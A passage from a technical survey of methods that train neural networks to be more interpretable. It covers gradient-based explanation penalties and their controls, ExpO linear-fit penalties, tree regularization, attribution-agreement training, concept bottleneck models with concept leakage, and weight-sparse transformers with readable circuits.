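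An explanation penalty has no direct effect between the training inputs. Suppose the training data consist of two points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a network learns the logit $z=3x_2-x_2^3$. Its gradient with respect to feature 2 is $3-3x_2^2$, which is zero at both points, so a penalty on that gradient is also zero. Yet the network ignores feature 1 and relies entirely on feature 2. Its predicted probability is 0.881 at (1, 1) and 0.119 at (1, −1). The prediction changes at values of feature 2 between −1 and 1, where there are no training examples to penalize.

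In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) trained a small network with a gradient penalty and no weight decay. The boundary between the classes ignored the irrelevant feature at every training point but curved in between. Strong weight decay straightened it. They also prove a similar result for Gaussian processes, which place a prior directly on functions. Even if the slope is zero at every training point, the output can change as the irrelevant feature varies, unless the prior heavily favours smooth functions. A gradient penalty therefore needs ordinary regularisation to extend its effect beyond the training examples, but too much regularisation can smooth away patterns the network needs.

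Heo and colleagues suggest changing the marked features during training and penalising the error under the worst change a search can find. They tested this on the sugar-beet leaves, replacing the agar background with a uniform colour. Accuracy on each network's worse class was 55 percent after ordinary training, 68 percent with the gradient penalty and 79 percent with worst-case changes. On a harder version of the decoy digits, neither method alone averaged above 73 percent, but the two together reached 97 percent. Judging by the gradients, this may be because the gradient penalty weakened the response to the digit as well as to the decoy, while the worst-case changes preserved the response to the digit but left some response to the decoy.

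### The factor that vanishes at one half

In the pneumonia example, the 2017 penalty vanished when the predicted risk was one half. The same happens in any two-class model, because the penalty uses the gradient of the summed log-probabilities and not of the logit. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\big[\log p+\log(1-p)\big]=(1-2p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_d}$$

so the penalty is the squared gradient of the logit multiplied by $(1-2p)^2$. For weights of (1, 1) at the input (1, 1), that factor is 0.58. With more classes, the penalty vanishes when all of them have equal probability.

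The task loss discourages a network from reducing the penalty by becoming uncertain, because the loss rises as the network assigns less probability to the right answers. How uncertain the network becomes depends on $\lambda$, which sets the balance between the task loss and the penalty.

### Choosing λ without clean data

Researchers usually choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, keeping the value that does best on held-out examples. If those examples contain the same shortcut, their scores don't show which value stops the model from relying on it. In the two-feature example, (1, 1) and (2, 0) would get identical validation scores. With real data, validation often gives the best score to a model trained with no explanation penalty, because a model that stops using a shortcut loses accuracy wherever the shortcut still works, as happened with the sugar-beet leaves.

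Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the explanation penalty and the task loss are about the same size, which in most of their experiments meant a value of 1,000. Accuracy was highest in this range, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. The rule is useful because a developer can follow it without any clean data, although Ross and colleagues needed clean test data to find out that it worked. It is only a rule of thumb, because the size of the penalty depends on the units of the features and on how many of them the user has marked, so matching the two terms may not have the same effect on another dataset.

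Some comparisons avoid the problem by tuning on data where the shortcut no longer works. Dembinsky and colleagues did this, as did Heo and colleagues with the decoy digits and Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) with chest X-rays in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. A developer who had such data could simply train on some of it.

Even when tuned this way, the 2017 penalty did badly on one of the X-ray tasks. The networks had to detect enlarged hearts in images from two sources. In training, nine tenths of the healthy patients came from one source and nine tenths of the sick patients from the other, and the test data reversed these proportions. An ordinary network scored 0.70 (guessing would score 0.5), and one trained with the 2017 penalty to ignore the edges of the images scored 0.57.

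### What happens with random targets

A 2020 control experiment tested directly whether the content of human explanations matters. It used visual question answering, in which a network answers a written question about a photograph. Networks often guess from the wording alone, because some answers are much more common than others. Researchers therefore use the VQA-CPv2 dataset, whose common answers differ between training and testing. For example, "no" is more common than "yes" in training but less common in testing.

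Two methods, HINT and SCR, had improved accuracy on this dataset by 8 to 10 points. Both train the network to be more sensitive to the photo regions people consider relevant. HINT penalizes the network for ranking regions differently from people, and SCR penalizes it when an unimportant region influences the right answer more than an important one does. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) repeated the training with the human scores inverted, so that irrelevant regions counted as important, and then with random scores. Without either method, the network answered 40.1 percent of the test questions correctly.

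| Training targets | HINT accuracy (%) | SCR accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human scores | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Inverted scores | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random scores, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random scores, redrawn on every pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 |

None of the differences between targets was statistically significant. Networks trained with human scores and those trained with random scores were also either both right or both wrong on about 90 percent of the questions.

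Shrestha and colleagues concluded that both methods work by making the network rely less on which answers were common in training. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84 percent to between 70 and 76 percent. The methods also lowered test accuracy on a version of the dataset where the common answers stay the same between training and testing. The researchers then tried a penalty that pulls the score of every answer, right or wrong, toward zero. This penalty uses no information about the image, and networks trained with it reached 48 to 49 percent accuracy.

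Almost all the improvement came from yes/no questions, where it helps most if the network stops relying on "no" being common. On questions that ask for neither a number nor a yes or no, SCR scored 48.0 percent with human targets and 45.1 percent with random ones, so the human targets may have had some value that doesn't show in the overall figures. The network without SCR scored 47.2 percent on the same questions, so any benefit was small.

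So an improvement over an unpenalized network is weak evidence that the human explanations mattered. But the result does not extend to every explanation-aware objective. In the leukaemia study, a real map of gene interactions improved predictions and a scrambled one did not. *VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) combined several objectives for answering questions about images and reached 43.8 percent on shifted test data with human targets, compared with 33.3 percent with random targets and 36.8 percent with neither.

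### Were the human targets any good?

A later objection is that the human targets in experiments like these were partly noise. The networks receive only a list of objects that detection software has found in the photograph. If the software mistakes a cow for something else, training the network to attend to the cow teaches it nothing useful. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) found that only 30 percent of the training questions in the GQA dataset came with all the relevant visual information, and that more than half of the objects the usual procedure marked as relevant were irrelevant.

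Reich and Schultz corrected the training inputs and the marks, then tested on shifted questions whose inputs contained the information needed to answer them. With the original inputs, HINT had scored a point lower than a network trained without it, and SCR had scored about the same as that network. After the correction, HINT scored 64.2 percent and SCR 64.3 percent, compared with 62.5 percent for a network trained on the corrected inputs alone. VisFIS, a method from Ying and colleagues, scored 68.8 percent.

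These gains are over an unpenalized network, so they could still include a general regularising effect. Reich and Schultz also paired the corrected inputs with the old, looser marks, which better tests whether the content of the marks matters. Every method did worse with the looser marks, by 0.4 to 2.4 points. A purely general effect would not explain why more accurate marks helped, but the difference was under one point for HINT and SCR.

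Accuracy on the test dataset, VQA-CPv2, also cannot establish that a network relies on the relevant part of the image. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), the same two researchers found that a standard network answered 36 percent of the questions correctly without relying on the relevant region, and only 14 percent while relying on it. Their stricter test keeps the question but changes the object in the image, for example replacing a cat with a dog, so that the right answer changes too. Four networks scored between 14 and 21 percent on this test. Training on corrected inputs raised the scores to between 59 and 64 percent, which suggests that poor inputs were a large part of the problem.

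### The controls a study needs

The most informative comparison is to repeat the training with random targets and with irrelevant ones in place of the human targets. These should cover as many features as the human targets, and each version needs its own search for the best $\lambda$, since a value that suits one kind of target may be too strong for another.

A study should also tune weight decay, an unmasked gradient penalty and a penalty on confidence, with the same effort and validation data as the explanation penalty. These may match the explanation penalty on accuracy, but they are less likely to match it on other outcomes. In experiments described in the next section, L1 and L2 regularisation left local fidelity unchanged.

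Simpler ways of using the same human marks should also be tested. Viviano and colleagues trained some networks on X-rays with all the pixels outside the mask shuffled. On the enlarged-heart task, these networks scored 0.77 on average, and the best penalty method scored 0.74. Results with the shuffled images varied a lot between training runs, so the difference may not be real, but the more complicated methods had no clear advantage.

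Shrestha and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy on both the training data and the shifted test, because a network that has learned better reasons should not get much worse at the questions it trained on. Researchers should also report which data they used to choose $\lambda$.

Researchers who claim that a model now relies on different evidence need to measure this with an attribution method that was not part of the training loss. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained a movie-review classifier so that its top-layer attention weights would match the words people had highlighted. The match rose from 36 to 79 on a scale from 0 to 100, but it stayed at 58 when they used a method that traces each word's contribution through all the layers.

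## Making a model easier to approximate with a simple explanation

A user with no view on which features should matter may still want a model whose behaviour can be described briefly. Some training methods are designed only for this. They penalize a network if a linear model or small decision tree approximates it poorly, or if two explanation tools explain it differently, so nobody has to draw masks or highlight phrases. In the pneumonia example, such a penalty could make the effect of asthma easier to see, but it would not push the model to treat asthma as either raising or lowering risk.

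### Penalizing a bad linear fit

LIME, a popular explanation tool, approximates a network's behaviour near a single input. It makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the network on them, and fits a linear model to the outputs. Each coefficient estimates how much the output would change if one feature rose by one unit. If the network's output curves sharply near the input, no linear model fits it well and the coefficients can mislead.

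Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, add the misfit to the loss. Their method, ExpO, goes through these steps for each training example $x$:

1. Sample $m$ random points $x'_1,\dots,x'_m$ near $x$.
2. Run the network $f$ on each point.
3. Fit a linear model to the outputs by least squares.
4. Penalize the mean squared difference between the linear model and the network.

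The penalty is therefore

$$R(f,x)=\min_{\beta}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(f(x'_j)-\beta^{\top}x'_j\big)^2$$

where $\beta$ holds the coefficients. The least-squares solution is a differentiable function of the network's outputs, so training can work out how each weight affects the error. The general objective in the first section included a desired explanation, $E$. ExpO has none, because it compares the network with its own best linear approximation, whatever the coefficients turn out to be.

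With $d$ features and $m$ sample points, the fit takes on the order of $d^3+d^2m$ operations for every training example, plus $m$ extra runs of the network. One of the datasets has 102 features, so $d^3$ alone is over a million. The fit also needs more sample points than features, because a linear model with $d$ coefficients can match $d$ points exactly, which leaves no error to penalize.

Plumb and colleagues therefore offer a version that needs less computation. It picks one feature at random, varies only that feature, and penalizes the error of a straight line fitted to the model's output. The computation grows only with $m$, and on a dataset with 90 features this version halved the time per training step. However, it does not penalize some interactions between features. For example, $x_1x_2$ is linear in each feature when the other is fixed, so its penalty is zero, even though no linear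 model of both features fits it exactly.

### Steep lines and shallow curves

ExpO and a smoothness penalty can rank the same functions in opposite orders, even though they look similar. An example is $f(x)=5x$ and $f(x)=x^2$ at the points −1, 0 and 1.

| | $5x$ | $x^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs at −1, 0 and 1 | −5, 0, 5 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Mean squared error of the best straight line | 0 | 2/9 |
| Squared slope at 0 | 25 | 0 |
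| Squared slope averaged over the three points | 25 | 8/3 |

The best-fitting line for $x^2$, allowing an intercept, is flat at a height of 2/3. It misses the three outputs by 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, so its mean squared error is 2/9. A gradient penalty at zero is 25 for the steep line and 0 for the curve, while a linear-fit penalty is 0 for the line and 2/9 for the curve. A feature with a strong but constant effect is easy to explain, and ExpO does not penalize it.

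For images, Plumb and colleagues use a different version, a smoothness penalty, because a change in one pixel means little to a person. It penalizes any change in the output near the training image. For points around zero, the penalty would be 25 times as large for the steep line as for the curve.

They also tested whether L1 and L2 penalties make networks easier to explain. On house prices, the error of LIME's linear model was 0.14 for an ordinary network, 0.13 with L1 and 0.12 with L2. On wine quality, it was 0.033, 0.034 and 0.047. The only clear improvement came on a dataset whose true relationship was already almost linear, where the error fell from an already tiny 0.0012 to below 0.0002.

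### What ExpO changes in the network

The main experiments used seven regression datasets, but the table leaves out the nearly linear one. All the errors are mean squared errors on test data, with the quantity to predict rescaled to a variance of one.

| Dataset | Prediction error: ordinary | ExpO | One-dimensional ExpO | LIME error: ordinary | ExpO | One-dimensional ExpO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
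| Auto MPG | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.041 | 0.011 | 0.029 |
| Communities | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.110 | 0.079 | 0.080 |
| Housing | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.140 | 0.057 | 0.064 |
| Music | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.112 | 0.066 | 0.080 |
| Wine quality | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.033 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 |
| Song release year | 0.583 | 0.557 | 0.548 | 0.117 | 0.029 | 0.058 |

The full version of ExpO cut LIME's error by 28 to 92 percent without making predictions noticeably worse. Plumb and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by prediction error on held-out data, so they did not trade accuracy for simplicity. The explanations often became shorter too. For one house, all eleven features had non-zero coefficients after rounding in LIME's explanation of the ordinary network, but only seven did in its explanation of the ExpO network.

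The medical test used records of 9,104 patients to predict who would die in hospital. Accuracy was 83.0 percent with ordinary training, 83.4 percent with ExpO and 82.0 percent with the one-dimensional version. LIME's error fell from 0.18 with ordinary training to 0.05 with ExpO and 0.09 with the one-dimensional version. These errors are harder to interpret because they are in logits. Halving every logit would cut the squared error to a quarter without changing any yes-or-no prediction, so part of the improvement could come from a less confident network.

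### A good fit can miss what makes the network useful

A simple model can approximate a network closely without being good at the network's task. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. The linear model accounted for 92 percent of the variance in those predictions but only 67 percent of the variance in the actual costs, compared with 87 percent for the network and 78 percent for a linear model fitted directly to the data. The gap between 67 and 78 percent is surprisingly large, since the best linear approximation of an accurate network should predict about as well as a linear model of the data. It may partly reflect how Eshbaugh fitted the models. Even so, the network's advantage over a linear model lay in the small part of its behaviour that the linear approximation left out.

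ExpO fits a separate linear model around each example, so the network can still curve gently across the whole dataset. Requiring a single linear model to fit all inputs is much more restrictive. *Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization with Surrogate Models for AI-Driven Edge Services* (Charalampakos, Tsouparopoulos and Koutsopoulos, 2025) trains a network together with one linear model that imitates it on all inputs. At every step, the algorithm mixes the gradients of the task loss and the imitation error in the proportion that gives the shortest combined vector, which provides a direction that reduces both losses whenever one exists. This mixing rule replaces a fixed weight $\lambda$.

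On house prices, the imitation error fell from 0.31 to 0.014, while the network's prediction error rose from 0.23 to 0.27, compared with 0.43 for a plain linear model. On a dataset of telescope signals, the network's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.86 to 0.82, halfway to the linear model's 0.78.

The telescope result is hard to explain, though. The imitation error fell to 0.00003, so the network's outputs typically differed from a linear function by about 0.005, yet the network classified clearly better than a linear model. Training may have narrowed the range of the outputs, which would lower the squared error without making the network more linear. Dividing the error by the variance of the outputs, as Eshbaugh's measure does, would rule this out.

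### Networks that output their own linear model

Some networks produce the linear explanation themselves. For each input, an interpretable mesomorphic network outputs coefficients and an intercept. It then multiplies each coefficient by the matching feature value and adds the products to the intercept to make its prediction. The explanation seems faithful by construction, because the prediction is that sum.

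*Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is not enough. Suppose the true relationship is $y=x_1+3x_2$ and the input is (2, 4), so the right answer is 14. Coefficients of (1, 3) give 14, but so do (7, 0), and the network can produce new coefficients for every input. It can therefore predict perfectly while its coefficients show no effect for the second feature. An L1 penalty on the coefficients makes the problem worse. The penalty is lower for (0, 3.5), which also gives 14, than for the true values, because 3.5 is less than 1 + 3.

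Their remedy is similar to ExpO. They create artificial neighbours by moving part of the way from one training example toward another of the same class. They then apply the first example's coefficients to each neighbour and penalize the squared difference between the result and the full network's prediction for that neighbour. Coefficients of (7, 0) stop matching the network's predictions as soon as the second feature changes. The network already supplies the linear model, so the method doesn't need ExpO's least-squares fit.

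In one simulation, the true effects of two features at a test point were 0.67 and 0.90. The original network put everything into the intercept and gave effects of −0.005 and 0.009. With the penalty, it gave 0.66 and 0.91, and the prediction error barely changed.

On seven real datasets, the penalty raised the average score from 0.808 to 0.818, where 0.5 is guessing. Scores rose on five datasets and fell on two, including a drop from 0.787 to 0.752 on one with 1,636 features. Ordinary logistic regression averaged 0.820. The penalty clearly repaired the explanations, but on these datasets a user could have had a simpler model without losing accuracy.

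### Penalizing the size of a decision tree

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient's breathing rate is above some value, and gives an answer at the end of each branch. A person can follow a small one by hand. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) train networks that a small tree can imitate.

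They measure complexity by *average path length*. They run the network on the training inputs, fit a decision tree to its yes-or-no answers, and average the number of questions on each input's path through the tree. If 80 percent of patients are classified after one question and the rest after four, the average is 1.6. Counting all the questions in the tree would penalize long branches even if only a few unusual patients reach them.

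Fitting a tree involves discrete choices, so average path length has no useful gradient. Wu and colleagues get around this with a second, smaller network, called the surrogate network, which takes all the weights of the main network as its input and estimates the path length. If $\theta_j$ is a set of weights, $\Omega(\theta_j)$ its true path length and $\hat\Omega(\theta_j,\xi)$ the estimate, the surrogate's own weights $\xi$ minimise

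$$\sum_{j}\big(\Omega(\theta_j)-\hat\Omega(\theta_j,\xi)\big)^2+\epsilon\|\xi\|^2$$

The surrogate is trained on weights the main network passes through during training, plus random ones. Its estimate of path length is differentiable, so it can serve as the explanation penalty. The estimate becomes inaccurate as the main network changes, so the surrogate needs regular retraining on recent weights. On speech recordings, retraining raised the time for one pass through the data from 2,116 to 3,977 seconds, but the average was close to the original figure when retraining was occasional. The main networks had at most hundreds of units, and estimating path length from every weight of a much larger network would be far harder.

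The medical tests used hourly records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis and records of clinic visits by 53,236 people with HIV. For trees with an average path of 20 to 30 questions, the sepsis networks scored 0.05 to 0.15 higher than networks with L1 or L2 penalties whose trees were equally long. On HIV, the advantage was 0.03 to 0.15 at path lengths of 10 to 15. It disappeared for very long trees, where every penalty was weak. The networks also did better than decision trees of the same size trained directly on the patient data.

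A sepsis specialist found some of the trees sensible. For instance, the tree for mechanical ventilation relied on four measures of how well a patient was breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital was stranger, since it gave a high risk to some young patients with no organ failure and a low risk to others with organ failure. This prompted hypotheses about what the records left out, as the asthma rule had for pneumonia.

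### One tree for each kind of patient

Whether a small tree can imitate a good model depends on the task. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) prove that there are exactly three cases for any yes-or-no concept and any set of simple questions. In the first, trees built from those questions cannot approximate the concept to every level of accuracy. In the second, they can, but there is no general limit on how deep they must grow as the accuracy rises. In the third, one fixed depth is enough for any accuracy and any distribution of data. In the first two cases, a strong penalty may produce a small tree only by changing what the network computes.

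Wu and colleagues divide the inputs into regions and fit a separate tree in each. Doctors suggested the regions, such as three levels of organ failure or five types of intensive-care unit. The method therefore uses the user's knowledge of which patients belong together, but not of which features should matter.

The penalty applies to the region with the longest average path. Penalizing the sum over regions worked poorly because the network could lower the sum by giving everyone in one region the same answer. In a simulation with five regions, an ordinary network was 83 percent accurate, with an average path of 17.9 questions. A single-tree penalty raised accuracy to 85 percent and shortened the average path to 6.3 questions, while the regional penalty gave 93 percent accuracy and an average path of 8.2 questions.

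An intensive-care specialist who looked at nine of the regional trees said the regions matched how he already thought about patients. He also noticed that the trees for sedation and ventilation were similar, and suggested new regions that took ventilation into account. These comments from individual doctors don't measure how well doctors predict the network.

### Simulating the tree or the network

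Someone who works through the tree by hand gets the tree's prediction, which may differ from the network's. On Wu and colleagues' medical test data, agreement between the two ranged from 81 percent for deaths in hospital among sepsis patients to 93 percent for the onset of AIDS. With regional trees, it ranged from 88 to 91 percent across six datasets. These percentages can overstate how well a tree matches the network. If a network predicts "no" for 90 percent of patients, a tree that always predicts "no" agrees with it 90 percent of the time.

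A neural network can match a decision tree's yes-or-no answers more easily than its scores. *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer, using a standard measure of how complex their output is. A tree's output jumps from 0 to 1 at a boundary, which makes it infinitely complex by this measure. But a smooth score of finite complexity can cross a threshold at exactly the same boundary. A tree that reproduces a network's yes-or-no answers may therefore still approximate its probabilities poorly.

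Wu and colleagues consider perfect agreement between the network and its tree undesirable in a sense, because they want the network to do better than a tree on difficult cases. This limits what the tree can explain. Where the two give the same answer, they are equally accurate, so any advantage in accuracy must come from the cases where they differ. If the network is chosen over the tree for its accuracy, the tree gives the wrong account of the network's predictions for the patients who justify that choice.

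A forum post about the method, *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, acknowledges that people cannot strictly simulate these networks. One commenter asked what happens if something goes wrong when the network and the tree disagree, and another asked why not just use the tree. If users must be able to check every decision, the tree is the better choice. A hospital that wants the network's accuracy could run both and warn the physician when the two disagree, but the physician would then have no explanation of the network's prediction for that patient.

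### Making explanation tools agree

Developers often run several attribution methods on the same network and find that they rank the features differently. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, train networks on which the methods agree. Their method, PEAR, compares the plain input gradient with *integrated gradients*, which averages the gradient along a straight path to the input. If $a$ and $b$ are the two lists of attributions, the loss to minimise is

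$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}}\;-\;\lambda\big[\mu\, s(a,b)+(1-\mu)\,p(a,b)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the Pearson correlation between the scores, $s$ is the Spearman correlation between their ranks, and $\mu$ sets the balance between the two. (The paper has a plus sign before $\lambda$, which would reward disagreement.) Both correlations are needed because features with nearly equal scores can swap ranks while the scores stay almost perfectly correlated. Ranks change in jumps, so training uses a smooth approximation to them.

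On California housing data, Schwarzschild and colleagues measured how often two explanation methods agreed on which of two features mattered more. Agreement between the two methods used in the loss rose from 87 to 96 percent. Agreement between LIME and SmoothGrad, neither of which was in the loss, rose from 56 to 79 percent. This suggests that the networks themselves had changed, since training could not directly fit those tools' outputs. On electricity data, the penalty lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, and on all three datasets the networks stayed more accurate than a linear model.

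Attribution methods could also agree because they had all become uninformative. To check this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features with no predictive value and counted how often at least one ranked among the five most important features. For LIME on the electricity data, the rate fell from 11.8 to 9.1 percent with the penalty, whereas random rankings would have given a rate above 98 percent. For SmoothGrad on bank marketing data, the rate fell from 43.1 percent to less than 1 percent. The attributions had clearly not turned into noise, but the test cannot show whether they rank the real features correctly.

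A network can satisfy this objective most easily by becoming more linear. The gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere, so the average gradient along a path equals the gradient at the end. Schwarzschild and colleagues took flat slices through the input space and fitted a linear model to the network's logits on each. The fitting error fell as $\lambda$ rose. Weight decay lowered the error by a similar amount but hardly improved agreement, so they concluded that linearity alone does not explain the effect. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because weight decay can shrink the logits, which lowers the absolute error even if the surface is just as curved.

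Attribution methods can also agree with each other without agreeing with the user. If every method reported that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk, a physician would still reject that reason. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that consensus does not in itself make a model more interpretable, and they did not test whether it helps people make better judgments. They propose a practical benefit, which is that a developer's choice of explanation tool would matter less. This is useful when the tools are right, but two gradient-based methods can agree because they make the same mistake.

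## Training the model's internal parts to be readable

The penalties for poor linear fits, large trees and conflicting attributions all depend on how a network's output responds to its input. A network can keep these penalties low even if nobody can tell what its internal units do. Other training methods act on those units directly. Concept bottlenecks train some units to represent things a user can name, such as a bone spur on an x-ray. Sparsity methods limit how many units or connections take part in a computation. This should leave less to decipher, but a researcher still has to work out what the remaining parts mean.

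### Predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model predicts in two stages. One network, $h$, scores a list of concepts in the input, and another, $f$, predicts the label from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, train the two together by minimising

$$\sum_{i}\Big[L_Y\big(f(h(x_i)),\,y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_{j}L_{C}\big(h_j(x_i),\,c_{ij}\big)\Big]$$

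where $y_i$ is the right label for example $i$ and $c_{ij}$ is the value a person has given to concept $j$. The first term is the task loss, and the second penalizes wrong concept scores.

Editing a concept score can change a bottleneck's prediction, whereas editing the reason the loan model gave would not have changed its decision. If the model mistakes a flaw in the image for a bone spur, a radiologist who notices the error can set the bone spur score to zero, and $f$ will produce a new prediction without retraining.

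Koh and colleagues tested this on about 36,000 knee x-rays, which radiologists had graded for arthritis severity on a four-level scale and for ten concepts. The bottleneck model's typical error was 0.42 grades, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. When a program replaced two of the concept scores with the radiologists' values, the error fell to about 0.3. Most of those values came from a single radiologist, so one doctor working with the model might achieve a similar improvement, but the researchers did not test this with doctors.

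On photographs of 200 bird species, described by 112 attributes such as wing colour, the bottleneck model misclassified 19.9 percent of the birds and an ordinary network 17.5 percent. Correcting attributes helped here too, but the test was made easier because the researchers gave every bird of a species the same attributes, so a full set of correct attributes is almost enough to identify the species.

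They also pasted each species onto its own type of background and changed the pairings for the test. The ordinary network then misclassified 63 percent of the birds, and the bottleneck misclassified 48 percent. Black wings occur in many species and so appear against many backgrounds, which makes the background a poor predictor of whether a bird has them.

Corrections only work if each score measures the concept it is named after. When Koh and colleagues lowered $\lambda$ to 0.01 on the x-rays, replacing the model's scores with the true values made its predictions slightly worse. Training had shaped the scores to help $f$, and they no longer matched the concepts well.

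### When a score carries more than its name

Scores can fail in this way even when they look accurate. Suppose a healthy knee gets a bone-spur score of 0.1 if the x-ray comes from one hospital and 0.2 if it comes from another. Both scores correctly indicate that a spur is unlikely. But if patients at one hospital tend to have worse arthritis, $f$ can use the difference between 0.1 and 0.2 to improve its prediction, and a radiologist reading the scores would not know that it was doing so.

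Researchers call this *concept leakage*. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the usual definition:

$$I(\hat C_j;Y)>I(C_j;Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity contains about another. The predicted score $\hat C_j$ contains more information about the label $Y$ than the concept's true value $C_j$ does. A score can also leak information about a different concept. In either case, a user who corrects the score may also overwrite the leaked information, with unpredictable effects.

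One remedy is to round each score to yes or no before passing it to $f$, which removes the difference between 0.1 and 0.2. Another is to train $f$ separately on the true concept values, so that training $f$ cannot influence how $h$ scores the concepts. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) goes further by using one model to describe an image in words and another to classify it from the caption alone. Other designs add a channel for information not covered by the named concepts, and *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that uses adversarial training to remove the named concepts from that channel.

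A low leakage score does not by itself show that a remedy has worked. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage for four designs, based on one training run each. The design with almost no leakage predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so training does not push extra information into its concept scores.

Preventing leakage also lowers accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is. Espinosa Zarlenga trained bird classifiers with only 22 concepts. A bottleneck whose stages were trained separately got 48 percent of the birds right, while a hybrid with 500 extra unnamed units got 73 percent.

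Large hybrids normally respond poorly to corrections, because $f$ can rely on the unnamed units instead. Espinosa Zarlenga fixed this by adding a loss term that measures the prediction error after setting every named concept to its true value. The hybrid then became more accurate as a program corrected its concepts. Of the five units with the largest weights for each species, an average of 4.3 were the same as in the separately trained bottleneck, compared with 2.0 without the new term.

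Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that this sort of leakage is benign, since a model without it would be much less accurate and no more explainable. The argument is convincing for a user who wants to correct the model but weaker for one who wants to check it for shortcuts, because 500 unnamed units could encode the background of a photograph as easily as the shape of a beak. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but considers them a problem for neural networks in general.

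### Concept bottlenecks for language models

Annotating concepts by hand is slow, so most bottlenecks for text are built with help from a language model. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier system that used GPT-4 to infer the concepts. The paper's own hate speech classifier instead uses a list of adjectives, because people can easily judge whether an adjective fits a text. *Concept Layers* (2025) adds a layer of concepts to an existing language model, so developers do not have to build a new model.

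The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built a library of more than 33,000 concepts by having software tag millions of documents and merge the tags. They then trained an annotator to label over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with these concepts. The concept layer sits just before the model's output, so the score for each candidate token $y$ is an exact sum:

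$$\ell_y=\sum_c\phi_c(y)+\rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is the part that no concept accounts for. A user can strengthen or suppress a concept by editing its contribution.

On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average for open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Those models also differ in other ways, so the better evidence comes from smaller models that the company trained with and without the concept layer. Over a thousandfold range of computing power, the layer slightly reduced performance, but the reduction did not grow with scale, and the company's measures of interpretability improved.

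The sum shows exactly how much the unit labelled "sports" contributed to an output, but not whether the unit encodes only sports. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" unit that also carries information about gender. The sum also does not show how the layers below computed the concept scores, and the researchers do not claim that the whole model is understandable.

The model also has units for concepts outside the library, which people have to find and name afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of them, including one for British spelling and one for broken Unicode characters. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) learns unnamed concepts at several layers, without a list of named ones.

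### Fewer connections

A *circuit* is a group of units and connections that together produce some behaviour. Circuits in ordinary networks are hard to trace because one unit often responds to many unrelated things and connects to thousands of others. If every unit takes input from 1,000 others, up to a billion paths lead to each unit through three layers, compared with at most 1,000 paths if every unit takes input from only 10. Having so few connections also leaves less room for one concept to be spread over many units.

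In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. This rule sets the number of zeros directly, unlike an L1 penalty, which also produces zeros.

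To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could do it with every other unit frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of equally accurate circuits in a dense model that predicted code just as well.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text.

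Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that a long list should dilute this average and make the model leave out the second bracket. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence of understanding than the circuit's size, because the researchers used their explanation to predict an error that nobody had been looking for.

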